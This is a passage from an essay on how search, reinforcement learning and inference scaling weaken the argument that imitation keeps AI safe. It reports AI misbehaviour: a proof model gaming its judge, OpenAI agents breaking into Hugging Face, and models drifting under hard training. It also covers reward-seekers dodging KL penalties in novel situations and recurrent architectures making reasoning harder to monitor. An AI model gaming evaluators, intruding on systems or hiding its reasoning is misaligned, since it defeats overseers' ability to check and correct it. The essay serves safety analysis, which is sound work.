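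The defender of imitation in this exchange agreed about the chess case as stated, but argued that a sufficiently good imitation of a human should also learn as humans do, and that future methods might achieve that. Gwern replied that a language model could write out a game search as text and train on the results. Byrnes accepted this, but it doesn't help the safety argument, because a system that learns from its own search is no longer purely imitating humans.

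So developers can either keep a system purely imitative and accept that it will be much less useful, or add another way of learning and give up the argument that imitation makes it safe. They have chosen the second. OpenAI and DeepSeek trained o1 and DeepSeek-R1 with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and Raschka expects the same of any leading model in the foreseeable future. Cohen and Hutter themselves argue informally in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) that their design for a cautious, reward-seeking agent would significantly outperform some human mentors, and therefore also imitators of those mentors.

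Byrnes's stronger claim, that no practical imitator could learn as people do over months, is still untested. Agents with fixed weights now improve over many hours by keeping files and notes, but their training included reinforcement learning, so they don't test his claim about imitators.

### Capability and character

Search with fixed weights complicates the argument for both sides. The weights may come entirely from imitation, but the system's choices also depend on an evaluator. The system can therefore become more capable than the people it imitates, whether or not it still acts much as they do.

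Chess and Go programs that searched with a moderate penalty for departing from a model of human play became much stronger without choosing less human moves. This is good evidence that an AI can become more capable without becoming less humanlike.

But a search selects whatever its evaluator rewards, and the evaluator may not measure everything people care about. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man program that learns from players who are always kind to the ghosts. If it then trains to maximise its score, it will soon stop being kind, because kindness earns no points. MiniMax's proof-writing model similarly learned to score well with its judge instead of proving things.

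In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) warns of a more worrying version, in which a model with generally "aligned" thoughts can learn to bend them if it gets enough training on very hard objectives. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Pachocki, they still followed a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training.

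These examples all involve further training. Search alone has more definite limits, which depend on how it works:

| Method | Largest possible increase in the probability of a given result |
|---|---|
| Choose among $n$ complete answers | $n$ times |
| Choose among $k$ candidates at each of $r$ steps | $k^r$ times |
| Tree search with a penalty for leaving the prior | depends on the penalty, which weakens as the search grows |
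| Repeated training on search results | no fixed limit |

Suppose an imitator would write a certain harmful ten-step plan once in a billion attempts. Choosing among 1,000 complete answers can't raise that probability above one in a million, even if the evaluator ranks the plan highest. Choosing among ten candidates at each step could raise it by a factor of up to $10^{10}$, which is more than a billion, so the plan's rarity under imitation no longer guarantees any protection. This compounding across steps helps stepwise search find rare correct solutions, and it also lets the search move far from human behaviour.

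Developers often add a penalty during reinforcement learning to keep a model near its imitative base. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue that this becomes unreliable for advanced systems, even if the base model predicts a trusted person's behavior very well. Under the usual formula, always taking an action to which the base model gives probability $p$ adds a penalty of $-\ln p$. In a familiar situation, the base model may give one chance in a billion to something the person would almost never do, for a penalty of about 20.7. In a strange situation, its predictions are less certain, and it may give the same action one chance in a hundred, for a penalty of only 4.6. A system seeking reward can therefore reduce the penalty for misbehaving by getting into situations that nobody in the training data ever faced. An imitator that asks for help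 when it is unsure would avoid this problem, but someone would first have to find a practical way to build one.

### Cost and access

Search can make a model much more capable, but users have to pay for that capability on every problem. Ryan Kidd's January 2025 post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* suggested that this might reduce some risks. At its highest setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per ARC-AGI task. At that price, it looks much less plausible that the developer of the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year on the computers that trained it, as in one well-known scenario.

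Kidd expected models that rely on heavy inference to be smaller, and so easier to steal, but hard for a terrorist group to run at full strength. A country with plenty of chips would have less difficulty. The difficulty of running such models partly replaces the imitation argument, since a system that exceeds human ability may be less dangerous if few groups can run it.

The protection doesn't last long, though. Kidd estimated that inference costs fall about tenfold a year, which would bring a $3,000 task down to $3 in three years. Experimental systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 a system's best run achieved one for 12 cents.

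Distillation also removes the cost barrier. In GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord distinguishes inference during deployment, which a company pays for each time someone uses the model, from inference during training, which produces a better model. Inference during training could speed up AI development while making the most advanced systems less visible to outsiders. If companies sold only cheap models distilled from private ones, as Gwern suggested, regulators who examined the product would learn little about the private model that generated its training data.

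### Testing at more than one budget

If a model's ability depends on how much computation it uses, a claim that it is "near human level" should specify how much. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Noam Brown argued that single-number benchmarks "obscure both capability and safety-relevant trends" and proposed plotting performance against compute instead. Companies' preparedness frameworks, their rules for judging when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, should also account for realistic heavy use.

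McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, make the related criticism that many evaluations use a single restrictive limit on inference compute, so a low score may reflect the test rather than the model. METR considers a fixed limit good enough when scores level off at low compute, but less useful when they keep rising.

An invented example shows what can go wrong:

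| Spending per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 40% |
| $10 | 55% | 55% |
| $100 | 60% | 70% |
| $1,000 | 65% | 85% |

At $1, model A looks more capable than model B, and if skilled people score 62%, both look safely below human level. At $1,000, both are above human level and model B is far ahead. A curve of score against spending would show this, but testing at the high end is expensive, and evaluators can rarely match the largest budgets that companies use themselves. Extrapolating the curve is risky because gains beyond a model's training budget vary so much.

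The EU's AI Act has the same problem. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and extra inference doesn't count towards that total. MIRI finds that such thresholds still partly work despite inference scaling, because models trained with more compute score higher at any given inference budget. Smaller models gain relatively more from extra inference on easy tasks, and larger ones on long, difficult tasks. A training threshold therefore still identifies the models with the highest potential, but it doesn't measure what a smaller model can do with a large inference budget.

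### Reading the reasoning

Long reasoning gave overseers one advantage, because much of it is ordinary text they can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. The paper explains that a standard transformer can't carry out a sufficiently long calculation without writing some of it down.

Kidd considered this a major benefit of inference scaling, as long as companies kept the reasoning in language. Kidd also expected reinforcement learning on chains of thought to reward good reasoning steps, but later withdrew that claim and concluded that more such training would be bad for safety. R1-Zero's training, which did not directly reward good reasoning steps, shows why.

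In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's new model would reveal less of its thinking. The technique is called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. Raschka explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that passes its internal results through the same 22 blocks of layers twice before writing a token. This gives the model the depth of 44 blocks while storing the weights of only 22.

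Some looped models can also use extra loops as inference-time compute that produces no text. Raschka describes an experimental model with 3.5 billion parameters that was trained with varying numbers of loops, so users could choose 8, 32 or 64 when running it. Its performance on a common-sense test mostly levelled off after about eight loops, but its performance on mathematics and programming improved with more.

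The report about Astra alarmed many safety researchers. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several of them worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might copy the method and take it further. Pachocki was also an author of the 2025 position paper. That paper asked developers to evaluate and report how well others can monitor their models' reasoning, as *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out.

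Pachocki answered that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, takes this to mean that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. Arithmetic supports this, since a model twice as deep as another still needs about 500 tokens for a long serial calculation that takes the shallower model 1,000. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, but said chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

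Raschka thinks Astra probably does use loops, but doubts they are the main reason for its shorter reasoning. More capable models make fewer mistakes and need less backtracking. For instance, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results. This is a good defence of looping, but overseers still have less reasoning to read, whatever the cause.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and calls preserving this kind of monitoring a core goal of the company's research. In "An Alien Mind", Pachocki gives better pretraining as one cause, because it has made models much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. Another is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning, so that a model has no direct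 incentive to make it look good, but this is harder when the reasoning is mixed with messages that developers have to supervise.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, partly supports this explanation. OpenAI found that base models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought. draganover (2026) collects more evidence of this in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. But OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, a cause that Pachocki's first answer seemed to dismiss. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

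### Where the reassurance still holds

Defenders of the imitation argument can reply that it still holds for a model trained only on human text that answers without search or long reasoning. Such a model has no evaluator to move its answers away from human habits. Without search, AlphaGo's human-trained policy network was weaker than the players it copied, and chess networks trained on human games fall well short of the best players.

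The argument also partly holds in fields without good evaluators, where longer reasoning often improves results little. Many of the abilities an AI would need to outmatch human oversight seem to fall in these fields. Nobody can easily check whether a ten-year plan to gain political influence will succeed, and no system can try the plan 10,000 times and keep the best result.

This is a serious reply, but it applies to fewer models than it once did. Few people use raw models of that sort, and even the base model behind DeepSeek-R1 had trained on web pages containing other models' answers. Distillation also stores the results of search in the weights, so a network that answers without searching, like AlphaGo Zero's raw network, may still be strong because of search.

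Some of the skills that matter most for oversight also have excellent evaluators. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, and an agent can often tell which within seconds. Pachocki writes that models are already becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems.
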